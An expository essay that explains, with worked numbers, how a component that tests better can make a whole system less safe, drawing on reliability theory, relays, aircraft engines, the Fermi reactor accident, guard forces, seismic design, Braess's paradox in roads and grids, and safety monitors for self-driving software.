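# When improving a component makes the whole system less safe

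## When a better part must make the whole safer, and when it need not

Most improvements to a complicated system are improvements to one part of it. An engineer fits a pump that breaks down less often, or a software company switches to a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless) that makes fewer mistakes. A part that tests better than the old one often makes the whole system safer, as the people who made the change expect. But engineering, medicine and software all have cases in which a part improved and the whole system did more harm, and researchers have measured the same effect in a self-driving simulation.

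A component here is any part of a system that people can change and test separately, such as a pump, a classifier, a human reviewer or a drug's effect on a single organ. The system is all the components working together. Many systems have several safeguards, called layers, each meant to stop harm that the others let through. A reversal is a change that improves a component by that component's own measure but makes the whole system less safe.

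Reliability theory, the mathematics of how systems fail when their parts fail, contains a proof that improving a part cannot make a certain kind of system less safe. When an improvement does make a real system less safe, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false for that system.

### Doing the job and doing no harm

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety, though people often confuse the two in everyday speech. Huang and Safie, in *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration*, define reliability as the probability that a system or component does what its designers intended, under stated conditions and for a stated time. They define safety as freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people, make them ill, or damage property or the environment. In their ice cream example, flavour and colour are matters of reliability, and toxicity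 is a matter of safety. A factory could therefore make ice cream that always has the right flavour but is toxic.

Huang and Safie work on rockets, where reliability and safety overlap much more, because most hazards of a rocket engine begin with a part failing to function. Even so, a more reliable design can be less safe. One engine is generally more reliable than several because it has fewer parts to fail, but a rocket with several engines is likely to be safer for its crew if it can keep flying after losing one.

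Accidents can also happen when nothing has failed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that components can all be working and still interact unsafely. It adds that employees can compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably, if they are pursuing some other goal. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor quotes a more general claim from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Another contributor replied that this is easy to establish if the claim covers all possible systems, since one counterexample is enough. That seems right, but it would be more useful to know which systems are exposed to this problem.

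### Why improvement cannot hurt a coherent system

The textbook *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications* (Huseby and Dahl, 2022) sets out the standard theory. Each component i has a state x_i, which is 1 if the component works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function, φ, gives the system's state, also 1 or 0, from the states of its components. For a question about safety, φ = 1 can stand for "no harm" and φ = 0 for "harm".

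In a series system every component has to work, so φ is the product of all the x_i. In a parallel system one working component is enough, so for two components φ = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2). Layers of safeguards form a parallel system, at least in theory, because harm gets through only when all of them fail.

A system is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- **Relevance.** For each component, there is at least one combination of states of the other components in which the system works if this component works and fails if it fails.
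- **Monotonicity.** φ never goes down when a component goes from failed to working.

Huseby and Dahl introduce monotonicity as the intuition that repairing a component should not make the system worse, and then include it in their definition of the systems they study. It is therefore an assumption about how a system is built, and the mathematics cannot show that a given plant or piece of software satisfies it.

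Now give each component a probability p_i of working, and suppose that the components fail independently, so that knowing the state of one reveals nothing about the others. Write h(p) for the probability that the system works. Write h(1_i, p) for the same probability when component i certainly works, and h(0_i, p) for when it has certainly failed. Component i works with probability p_i, and in that event the system works with probability h(1_i, p). Component i fails with probability 1 − p_i, and then the system works with probability h(0_i, p). Adding the two gives

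h(p) = p_i·h(1_i, p) + (1 − p_i)·h(0_i, p).

This step needs independence. Without it, learning that component i works would change the probabilities for the other components as well. Collecting the terms in p_i turns the equation into a straight line:

h(p) = h(0_i, p) + p_i·[h(1_i, p) − h(0_i, p)].

The bracket is the slope of h with respect to p_i. It equals the average, over all states of the other components, of φ with component i working minus φ with component i failed. In a coherent system that difference is always 0 or 1, so the average cannot be negative. Raising p_i therefore increases h or leaves it unchanged. Huseby and Dahl prove that h strictly increases if component i is relevant and all the reliabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

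Suppose two layers stop a hazard with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Harm gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Improving the first layer to 0.95 lowers that probability to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

The slope is known as Birnbaum importance, after Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in the late 1960s. *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems* (Andrews and Beeson, 2003) describes it as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where this one determines whether the system works. In the example, the first layer has an importance of 0.2, the probability that the second layer fails. Engineers use the measure to rank components and decide which to improve. A negative slope would mean that improving the component does harm, and the proof rules that out for coherent systems with independent parts.

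### When failures depend on each other

Components of real systems often fail together. Two sensors may share a power supply, and two reviewers may have had the same training. Huseby and Dahl note that the system's reliability then depends on the full joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of working and failed components. Someone who knows only the reliability of each component can calculate only upper and lower bounds on the system's reliability.

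Dependence between components does not by itself make improvement dangerous, though. In *Comparing the reliability of coherent systems with heterogeneous, dependent and distribution-free components*, Torrado (2026) separates the probability that each component has failed by a given time from the copula, a function that describes how the failures depend on one another. If the copula and the system's logic stay fixed, the system's failure probability is an increasing function of the components' failure probabilities, so a more reliable component cannot make the system less reliable. It can do so if the change that improves the component also alters the copula.

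One family of copulas that Torrado uses makes this easy to calculate. If two components fail with probabilities u and v, both fail with probability

min(u, v)^θ · (u·v)^(1−θ),

where θ runs from 0 (independent failures) to 1 (the strongest dependence in the family). Suppose two layers each fail with probability 0.1, independently. Both fail with probability 0.01. A new version of the first layer fails half as often, with probability 0.05, but it shares some weaknesses with the second layer, so that θ is now 0.5. Both layers now fail with probability of about 0.016. One layer has become twice as good and the harm has risen by more than half. Had θ been 0.5 all along, the same improvement would have cut the harm from about 0.032 to 0.016.

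A stronger guarantee needs no assumption about independence or copulas. Suppose the new component's failure set (the cases on which it fails) is a subset of the old one's, and every other component behaves on each case exactly as it did before. Then no component is in a worse state on any case, and by monotonicity neither is the system. The system therefore cannot fail on any case it used to get right.

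A lower number of failures gives no such guarantee. Suppose two filters screen 1,000 dangerous inputs. The old first filter misses 100 of them, the second misses 50, and 5 get past both. A new first filter misses only 50. If those 50 are among the old 100, at most 5 inputs still get past both filters. But they could also be the same 50 that the second filter misses. Then all 50 get through, ten times as many as before, even though the first filter's error rate has halved. A tester who counts only the first filter's misses can't tell these two cases apart, because the count is 50 in both.

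### Four conditions

Together, these arguments give four conditions. If all four hold, a component that improves by its own measure cannot make the system less safe.

1. The component's measure counts the failures that matter for safety.
2. The system's logic is coherent.
3. The component's remaining failures are a subset of its old ones, or else its failures are independent of the other layers, both before and after the change.
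4. Everything else stays as it was, including the other components, the people involved and the cases that the system meets.

It is easy to forget that independence must hold both before and after the change. Suppose the old component failed often, but only on cases that another layer always caught, so no harm got through. A new component that fails less often, and independently of that layer, will sometimes fail on a case the layer misses, which makes the system less safe than before.

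The condition "everything else stays as it was" also doesn't hold if changing one component affects how often another fails. Huseby and Dahl describe an electrical unit with a capacitor that protects it from high voltage. In their model the capacitor is irrelevant, meaning that at any given moment the machine works if the electrical unit works, whatever state the capacitor is in. Yet the capacitor prolongs the life of the unit, and therefore of the machine. Changing the capacitor would leave φ unchanged but could still change the unit's failure probability.

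An improvement that violates one of these conditions can make the whole system less safe, but many such improvements still make it safer.

### The leaking pipe

Coherence is the condition whose failure is easiest to show with simple arithmetic. *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (Sharvia and Papadopoulos, 2008) discusses an oil supply that runs through a pipe. Oil leaks if the pipe has a hole and the pump is working, but if the pump has failed, there is no oil to leak.

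Suppose the pipe has a hole with probability 0.01 and the pump independently fails with probability 0.2. The probability of a leak is then 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the owner buys a better pump, which fails with probability 0.05, the probability of a leak rises to 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The pump fails a quarter as often, but a leak is almost a fifth more likely.

The same change makes the system better at delivering oil, which takes a sound pipe and a working pump. The probability of having both rises from 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Buying the better pump has therefore made the system more reliable but less safe. The straight-line equation still holds, but the argument that its slope cannot be negative does not. The probability of no leak is 0.99 when the pump is certain to work and 1 when it is certain to fail, so the slope is −0.01.

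Safety engineers have argued for decades over whether fault trees should include cases like this. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and traces it down to the component failures that could cause it. A tree that joins only failures, using only AND and OR gates, is coherent. The oil leak also needs a NOT gate, because it happens when the pipe has a hole AND the pump has NOT failed.

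The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left NOT gates out of its 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the leading technical source on the method. Sharvia and Papadopoulos explain that if a working component can cause an accident, its failure can prevent one, and the Handbook treats such lucky failures as too unlikely to belong in a fault tree. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, still teach the guideline as "Assume no miracles". If a component's normal functioning would let the accident proceed, the analyst assumes that it does function normally.

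Andrews and Beeson report another objection, that a system in which working parts contribute to failure is simply badly designed, and they grant that NOT gates complicate the analysis and sometimes add no information. Many engineers also reason that the probability of a component working is close to 1, so leaving that probability out of the sum changes very little.

Johnston and Matthews answered in 1983, in work that Sharvia and Papadopoulos summarise, that the probability that a component works is not always close to 1, particularly in conditions it was never built for. A power supply in a storm is one example. They also argued that the NOT gate helps designers find a remedy. If the tree traces the leak only to the hole, the designer can only protect the pipe. With the NOT gate, the designer can see that cutting off the oil would prevent the leak, and can add a device that does so automatically.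 Johnston and Matthews called the result an "island of success", meaning a safe state that operators reach by forcing one more component to fail.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Assuming no miracles does little harm when an analyst wants to know how dangerous the plant is. Treating the pump as certain to work gives a leak probability of 0.01, which is slightly too high for either pump, and an overestimate is the safer error. But an analyst who wants to know what effect the new pump will have gets 0.01 both before and after the purchase, and so misses the reversal completely.

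Andrews and Beeson extended Birnbaum's measure to such systems by splitting it into failure criticality and repair criticality. A component is failure-critical if the system is working but would fail if the component failed, and repair-critical if the system is working but would fail if the component were repaired. In the oil plant, the pump is never failure-critical for a leak, and its repair criticality is 0.01, the probability of a hole in the pipe. Beeson and Andrews (2003) then split four other common measures in the same way in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*.

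A component can score as repair-critical without being a danger. Andrews and Beeson apply their measure to a gas detector with two sensors, a logic unit, an alarm and two relays, one to shut down the process and one to cut the power. They analyse one outcome, in which the alarm warns the operator but neither relay works. The alarm and the logic unit are only repair-critical, because if either has failed there is no warning and this outcome cannot occur. But when there is gas and both relays are stuck, a silent alarm is surely worse than a warning. Repairing the alarm makes the accident milder, and it looks harmful only because the analysis leaves out the worse accident, whereas the working pump in the oil plant does cause the spill.

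Andrews and Beeson do not recommend making even repair-critical components less reliable. They advise reducing the chance that the dangerous combination arises and repairing the other failures first. For the oil plant, that means repairing the pipe before restarting the pump.

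## Stronger parts, extra backups and added links in engineering

The pump in the oil plant did harm by working. People more often expect a part to do harm by failing, and they usually guard against that with a backup that does the job when the main part can't. If parts can only work or fail, the mathematics of coherent systems shows that adding a backup in parallel never makes the system less reliable. But many real parts can fail in two opposite ways, and a system of such parts can have too many backups.

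### Two ways to fail

A relay is a switch that an electric signal opens and closes. It can stick open, so no current flows when someone wants it, or stick closed, so nobody can cut the current off. When n relays are wired in parallel, current flows if any one of them is closed. Each relay independently sticks open with probability a and closed with probability b.

The bank of relays cannot switch the current on if all n relays are stuck open, which has probability a^n. It cannot switch the current off if even one relay is stuck closed, which has probability 1 − (1 − b)^n. These two failures cannot happen together, so the probability that the bank works is

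R(n) = (1 − b)^n − a^n.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the results are:

| Relays | Cannot switch on | Cannot switch off | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.143 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.185 | 0.814 |

The second relay helps, the third undoes most of the gain, and four relays are worse than one. Adding a relay to a bank of n changes R by

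a^n·(1 − a − b) − b·R(n).

The first term is the chance that all the other relays are stuck open and the new one works. The second is the chance that the new relay sticks closed and ruins a bank that was working. For the third relay, the gain is 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 and the loss is 0.05 × 0.8925, or about 0.045. The gain shrinks tenfold with each further relay, while the loss hardly changes.

Reliability engineers have long known that adding parts does not always make a system more reliable. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with working out the best number of units when each can fail in two ways. The result holds even when the parts are not identical. In *A simplified approach for reliability evaluation and component allocation*, Anzanello randomly assigned different failure probabilities to ten parts and added them one by one to a parallel system, but the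 extra parts did not make it more reliable.

Whether the extra relays make the system less safe depends on what the current powers. If it runs an emergency cooling pump, the dangerous failure is not switching on, and more relays help. If it heats a furnace, the dangerous failure is not switching off, and going from one relay to four raises the chance of that failure from 5% to 18.5%. An engineer who tested only whether the furnace starts would see steady improvement, because each added relay makes the bank more likely to switch on.

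The same four relays can be much more reliable in a different arrangement. Page and Perry (1988), in *Optimal `series-parallel´ networks of 3-state devices*, point out that a pure series or pure parallel layout would be the most reliable if only one kind of failure were possible. When both kinds are possible, a mixed layout can be more reliable. For example, the four relays can be wired as two parallel pairs in series. Unwanted current then flows only if each pair contains a relay that is stuck closed, and the bank works with probability 0.971, compared with 0.814 for four in parallel.

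Aircraft engines follow the same formula. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an engine that fails on one flight in ten. One in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft survives the other failures as long as one engine keeps running. An explosion is like a relay stuck closed, because a single one is enough to cause disaster. Each engine explodes with probability 0.01 and stops without exploding with probability 0.09, so an aircraft with n engines survives with probability 0.99^n − 0.09^n. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four.

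Real engines are far better than this, but Boeing reached the same conclusion with its own figures. Downer reports that the company argued its 777 was safer with two engines because there was less risk of one failing catastrophically. Such a failure occurred in July 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, which the industry had thought could not all fail together. The accident shows how one engine can disable other systems, but not how many engines are best.

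Backups also need switching equipment to detect a failure and bring the backup into use. Downer observes that engineers cannot keep adding backups to the switching equipment, since those backups would need switching equipment of their own. Some single point of failure always remains. Suppose a unit fails one time in 100, and adding a second unit cuts that to one in 10,000. If the switching equipment disables both units one time in 50, the system fails more often than a single unit would.

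### The liner that blocked the coolant

An accident at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, which had an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, is one of the clearest cases of a safety feature causing the kind of harm it was meant to limit. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), someone realised late in the design that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel, where enough of it could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The designers therefore added a cone-shaped guide below the core to spread the molten fuel, and covered it with six thin sheets of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. Touran (2022) dates the zirconium to 1959.

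The sodium flowed upwards past the cone and into the core. Two of the sheets came loose, and the flow carried them up against the underside of the core, where they blocked the coolant. On October 5, 1966, two fuel assemblies partly melted. Touran puts the blockage at 97% of the coolant flow to those assemblies.

Finding both sheets took years. Workers removed one in March 1968, and inspectors found the other, bent and flattened, in the drained reactor later that year. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged the second sheet the more likely cause because it had a broad flat surface.

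The operators had had warnings. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August the difference was 40 to 47%. Lochbaum reports that they suspected faulty thermometers, moved four assemblies to check, and restarted the reactor in October. There would have been no blockage without the liner, but the operators' failure to detect it also contributed to the damage.

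According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the liner was meant to guard against a complete loss of coolant flow, but engineers later decided that this accident was impossible and did not replace the missing liners. If they were right, the sheets had no safety benefit to offset the partial meltdown.

The liner, like a relay, could fail in two ways. It could fail to withstand molten fuel, the failure its designers had in mind, or it could come off. Lochbaum argues that a design review could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if the liner broke loose. That is easier to say in hindsight, but testing the zirconium's resistance to heat could not have answered the question, because the answer depended on the rest of the reactor.

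The repair protected the coolant inlets, which had been easy to block. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records that the owners fitted guards at the inlets of all the assemblies in the high-pressure region of the core. The NRC's *Selected SFR Operating Experience*, a set of training slides, adds that later designs give each assembly several inlets so that no outside object can block all of them.

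### Whether more guards can mean less security

Using people as backups raises further problems, because each person knows the others are there. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory of backups to guards at nuclear sites. Experts were urging the US Congress to add guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that this could reduce security.

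Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can make a site less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat all the others, just as one exploding engine can destroy an aircraft. Sagan called this a common-mode error, meaning a single fault that makes every component fail. Guards who know that others are on duty may also make less effort, which he called social shirking. Finally, managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, which he called overcompensation. In the passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*, he explains that engineers tend to overlook shirking because mechanical backups are "unaware of each other's existence".

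Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another, and added that hurried hiring can mean tired guards, weaker background checks and less training. Interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American plants. But he objected that nobody had public data on how strong Sagan's effects were, and he showed how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

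In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero. Bunn kept the rest of the model but had each additional guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and even 15 guards still stop about 70%. With a multiplier of 0.95, the share of attacks stopped rises to almost 100% and stays there until the guard force is far larger.

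Bunn also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. With more guards, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes an insider less dangerous. One traitor among the guards is a serious problem when five of them face three attackers, but probably not when there are 20.

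Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three reasons in a simulation. The site needs ten guards but starts with eight, and managers keep hiring as long as they see a shortfall in security. With nothing else in the model, security rises to the desired level and stays there. He then added insiders, whose number grows with the number of guards, and grows faster once there are more guards than the managers can supervise. With insiders, security rises at first but falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes the problem worse.

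In the simulation, neither shirking nor overcompensation reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse when both were present. In longer runs, overcompensation repeatedly brought the site to a point where insiders could cause it to fail. The model therefore fully supports Sagan's argument about insiders, but it supports his argument about shirking only to the extent that shirking makes insiders more dangerous. Ghaffarzadegan found that the decline went away if managers increased their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more.

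In Ghaffarzadegan's model, security recovers from shirking because managers keep hiring until they have made up the loss, but a real site might stop sooner. The model assumes that a guard's effectiveness falls to 0.7 when a site has 1.2 times as many guards as it needs, and to 0.55 when it has twice as many or more. If a site that needs ten guards stopped at 12, they would do the work of only 8.4, less than ten guards would do. *Redundancy and Reliability*, which models the problem mathematically, concludes that free-riding alone can make a system with more backups less reliable.

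None of this comes from actual attacks, which are too rare to provide much evidence. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Those exercises could settle some of the dispute, but they would probably understate shirking, because guards who know they are being tested are likely to pay attention. Sagan has shown that adding guards can backfire, but how often this happens is still unknown.

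### Strength that moves the failure elsewhere

In the cases so far, someone added a part. Strengthening an existing part can also do harm, and engineers who design buildings for earthquakes have rules against it.

Designing an ordinary building to survive a severe earthquake without any damage would usually cost far too much, so engineers choose where the damage will happen. In a reinforced concrete frame, they usually choose the ends of the beams. The steel bars inside the concrete stretch there, which lets the beam bend a long way without breaking and absorb the energy of the shaking. They make everything else strong enough to withstand the largest forces that the bending beams can pass on. Engineers in New Zealand did much to develop this approach, called capacity design, in the 1970s.

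It works only if the beams really are the weak point. Concrete beams can also fail in shear, which means that they crack diagonally and break suddenly. When an earthquake pushes a frame sideways, the shear force in a beam is limited by the bending strength at its two ends:

V = (M_1 + M_2) / L,

where M_1 and M_2 are the bending strengths and L is the length between them. Suppose that a beam 6 metres long has a bending strength of 300 kilonewton-metres at each end and can resist a shear force of 120 kilonewtons. (The sum leaves out the weight that the beam carries.) The shear force cannot exceed 600/6 = 100 kilonewtons, because at that point the ends begin to bend. The beam sags and cracks but holds together.

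Now suppose the steel supplier delivers bars 40% stronger than the engineer ordered. Bending strength rises to about 420 at each end, so the ends would not give way until the shear force reached 140 kilonewtons. The concrete fails first, in shear, at 120 kilonewtons. The stronger beam carries more force than the original before it gives way, but then it snaps, whereas a beam that bends can keep holding up the floor while an earthquake continues.

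Building codes therefore limit how strong some reinforcing steel may be. The usual American grade for earthquake-resistant frames must have a yield strength, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently, between 60,000 and 78,000 pounds per square inch. For New Zealand's main earthquake grade, the range is 500 to 600 megapascals. According to the commentary to the American Concrete Institute's building code, steel much stronger than the designer assumed can lead to brittle failures, which should be avoided even if they would occur at higher loads than the design expects. The limits apply to the steel's actual strength because the danger comes from bars that are stronger than their label.

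A similar rule protects columns. If the beams in a frame bend, the building sways but stays up, whereas if the columns of one storey bend at top and bottom, that storey can collapse under the weight above it. The American code requires the combined bending strength of the columns at a joint to be at least 1.2 times that of the beams. Strengthening only the beams could use up that margin and move the damage into the columns.

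Walls can have a similar effect. Builders sometimes fill the lower half of the space between two columns with masonry, leaving windows above. The wall holds the lower half of each column still, so only the upper half can bend. The same formula applies, with the column's free height replacing the beam's length, so halving that height doubles the shear force the column may have to resist. Engineers have found columns broken in this way after many earthquakes.

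Evidence from the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles also suggests that overly strong steel can contribute to damage. Inspectors found fractures at welded joints in more than a hundred steel-framed buildings. Researchers later attributed the fractures to several causes, including brittle weld metal, the design of the joints, and beam steel that was often much stronger than its specification required. The stronger beams passed more force to the welds before yielding. Because these causes acted together, the Northridge damage cannot be used to measure the effect of the extra strength alone.

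An electrical fuse is a deliberately weak piece of wire that melts before the rest of the circuit overheats. Someone tired of replacing 15-amp fuses could fit a 30-amp one, which would be better in the sense that it interrupts the supply much less often. But if the wiring in the wall is safe only up to 15 amps, an overload would now melt the wiring instead of the fuse.

### A new road that slows everyone down

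A part can also get worse because an improvement elsewhere increases its load. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example, which comes from road traffic, in 1968.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. They can take either of two routes, each with a narrow road and a wide one. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and second on the southern route. A narrow road takes n/50 minutes when n cars use it, and a wide road always takes 25 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each narrow road carries 500 cars and every journey takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

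The city then builds a short link between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes one minute to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first to try it needs about 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 minutes, so others follow, until all 1,000 use both narrow roads. Each narrow road now takes 20 minutes and the journey takes 41. Nobody can do better by going back to a wide road, because that would take 20 + 25 = 45 minutes. The new link has made every journey six minutes longer, although the original roads themselves have not changed.

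In 1990, New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day, and *The New York Times* reported that traffic moved better than usual. This was a rough test of Braess's example, but one unusual day proves little because some people may have left their cars at home. The drivers in Braess's example also lose only time and don't become less safe.

In an electricity grid, the same kind of redirection can cause a blackout. When power has parallel paths, more of it flows along the one with less reactance, which is a line's opposition to alternating current, without anyone choosing the route. Suppose a power station sends 200 megawatts to a city along two paths. Path A has two lines in a row, each with a reactance of 1, and path B is a single line with a reactance of 2, so each path carries 100 megawatts. The second line on path A can carry at most 110 megawatts, and path B can carry 150.

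The grid company doubles the first line on path A by building an identical one beside it. That halves the reactance of this stretch to 0.5 and lowers path A's total to 1.5. Path A's share of the power rises to 200 × 2/3.5, or about 114 megawatts, which overloads its unchanged second line. If protective equipment disconnects that line, all 200 megawatts move to path B, which cannot carry them, and the city loses power. The company could have avoided this by upgrading the second line as well.

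Researchers have found similar effects in more realistic models. In *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage* (2012), Witthaut and Timme studied whether generators stay in step with one another, as they must for an alternating-current grid to work. Some new lines in their model helped the generators stay in step, while others made it impossible. In *Understanding Braess' paradox in power grids* (2022), Schäfer and colleagues produced the paradox in a small alternating-current grid they built in a laboratory. They also worked out how planners can use a network's layout to predict which extensions will do harm.

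Adding too many connections between whole grids can also make large failures more likely. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht simulated two networks in which an overloaded point sheds its load onto its neighbours. Adding a few links between the networks made the largest cascades rarer, because each network could pass some of its load to the other, but adding many made them more likely, because large cascades could also spread between the networks. An intermediate number of links was best, much as there is a best number of relays. The model moves load by simple rules and leaves out the physics of electric current, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular number of connections.

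A power grid can also become more dangerous because its operators get better at preventing small failures. *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson, 2003) models a grid in which demand for electricity grows slowly and engineers strengthen lines that have failed in a blackout. When operators in the model could deal with any overload affecting only a few lines, small blackouts became rarer but large ones became more frequent.

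In the model grid, engineers strengthen lines only after small blackouts reveal which ones are too weak. If operators prevent those blackouts, the weak lines stay in place while demand continues to rise, and more of the grid runs close to its limit. A failure that the operators don't stop can then spread further. The effect depends on this upgrade rule, so it might not apply to a company that upgraded its lines according to how heavily they were loaded, since that company would not need blackouts to identify the weak ones.

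In North American records, very large blackouts are much more common than they would be if lines failed independently, and the model reproduces that pattern. But the records do not show what would have happened under a different policy, so the claim that preventing small blackouts causes large ones still rests on simulation. The evidence that a new line can destabilise a grid is somewhat stronger, because Schäfer and colleagues saw it happen in laboratory-scale hardware.

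## A monitor that suits the old component's failures

Unlike a backup relay or a second engine, which does the same job as the part it backs up, a monitor watches another component and steps in when it detects danger, as automatic emergency braking does in a car. Monitors appeal to developers of self-driving vehicles because the driving is often done by a neural network, a program that learns from examples and that nobody can verify line by line. The monitor can be much simpler than the network. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call simplicity a key characteristic of monitors because it helps make them highly reliable.

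A monitor that catches a component's current mistakes well may be bad at catching the mistakes a better component would make.

### The usual calculation

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a rate p, which counts every failure that would cause an accident if nothing intervened. The monitor's coverage, c, is the share of those failures that it detects and stops. The rest get through, so

accident rate = p(1 − c).

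This formula could greatly reduce the testing needed. To match the average German driver, a self-driving car must have fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025). Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 300,000 hours without an accident. But suppose the driving software fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor stops 99% of those failures. Then p(1 − c) is 0.001 × 0.01, or one accident per 100,000 hours. A few thousand hours of driving could establish p, and simulated hazards could establish c. Each time the developers retrained the driving software, they would only have to measure p again.

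*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes this reasoning and calls it illusory. The formula is correct, but it is a mistake to measure c with one version of the driving software and use that value for the next.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the theory for a program and a checker, a monitor that looks for errors in the program's output. In one of their examples, the program calculates the sine of an angle. For the angles they consider, the sine never exceeds 1 or the angle itself (in radians). A checker can therefore raise an alarm whenever the output is above 1 or noticeably above the angle, without calculating any sines.

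The sine of 0.5 is about 0.48. If a bug makes the program return 0.9 instead, the checker raises an alarm, but if a different bug makes it return 0.3, the checker accepts the answer. The same checker could therefore have 100% coverage of a program whose wrong answers are all far too high and no coverage of one whose wrong answers are all too low. Popov and Strigini conclude that measuring a checker in isolation is "suspect or meaningless".

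Most components fail in several ways, and a monitor is better at stopping some failures than others. If p_k is the rate of dangerous failures of kind k, and c_k is the monitor's coverage of that kind, then

accident rate = Σ p_k(1 − c_k), and c = Σ p_k·c_k / p.

The overall coverage c is an average of the monitor's coverage of each kind of failure, weighted by that kind's share of the component's failures. Changing the component can therefore change c even if the monitor handles each kind of failure exactly as well as before.

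Suppose a car meets two kinds of hazard. The monitor stops 90% of collisions with vehicles ahead, but only 20% of collisions with pedestrians who step out from the side. Over some distance, the old driving software would cause 80 collisions of the vehicle kind and 20 of the pedestrian kind. The monitor stops 72 and 4 of them, so its coverage is 76% and 24 accidents happen. Here are two possible replacements:

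| Driving software | Vehicle hazards | Pedestrian hazards | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| New version A | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| New version B | 10 | 35 | 36% | 29 |

Both new versions fail less than half as often as the old one, and both reduce the monitor's coverage. Version A still makes the car safer because it only removes hazards, while version B makes it less safe because it adds hazards that the monitor usually misses. A reversal requires an increase in the number of failures that get past the monitor, not just lower coverage. This increase cannot happen if the new component fails only on cases where the old one also failed.

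Writing p′ and c′ for the values after the change, a reversal occurs when

p′(1 − c′) > p(1 − c).

The system becomes less safe only if the share of failures that the monitor misses grows by a larger factor than the component's failure rate shrinks. If the component fails half as often, the missed share must more than double. A monitor with 60% coverage would have to fall below 20%, but one with 99% coverage would only have to fall below 98%, so a better monitor leaves less room for error. Telling 98% from 99% with any confidence would take more than a thousand dangerous failures of each version, and a good component doesn't produce many.

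Popov and Strigini point out that even an ordinary bug fix could make the whole system less safe if it removes errors that the checker always caught but introduces rarer ones that the checker cannot detect.

### When a coverage figure can be reused

Testers can also get c wrong without changing the component at all. A common method is to sort the inputs into types, measure coverage on each type, and average the results according to how often each type occurs. Popov and Strigini show that this gives the wrong answer unless the component's failures and the checker's coverage are uncorrelated across inputs. If f is the component's chance of failing on a given input, c_x is the checker's coverage on that input, and c̄ is the average of c_x over all inputs, the true rate of undetected failures is

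p(1 − c̄) − Cov(f, c_x).

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy. The component fails on 0.1% of these, and the checker catches 99% of the failures. On the other 10%, the component fails 5% of the time, and the checker catches 60% of the failures. The checker's average coverage across all inputs is about 95%, and an estimate based on that average is that 0.03% of inputs lead to an undetected failure. The true rate is 0.2%, about seven times as high, because most failures occur where the checker is weak. In other systems, the component could fail most where the checker is strong, and the estimate would then be too high, so the simple average gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

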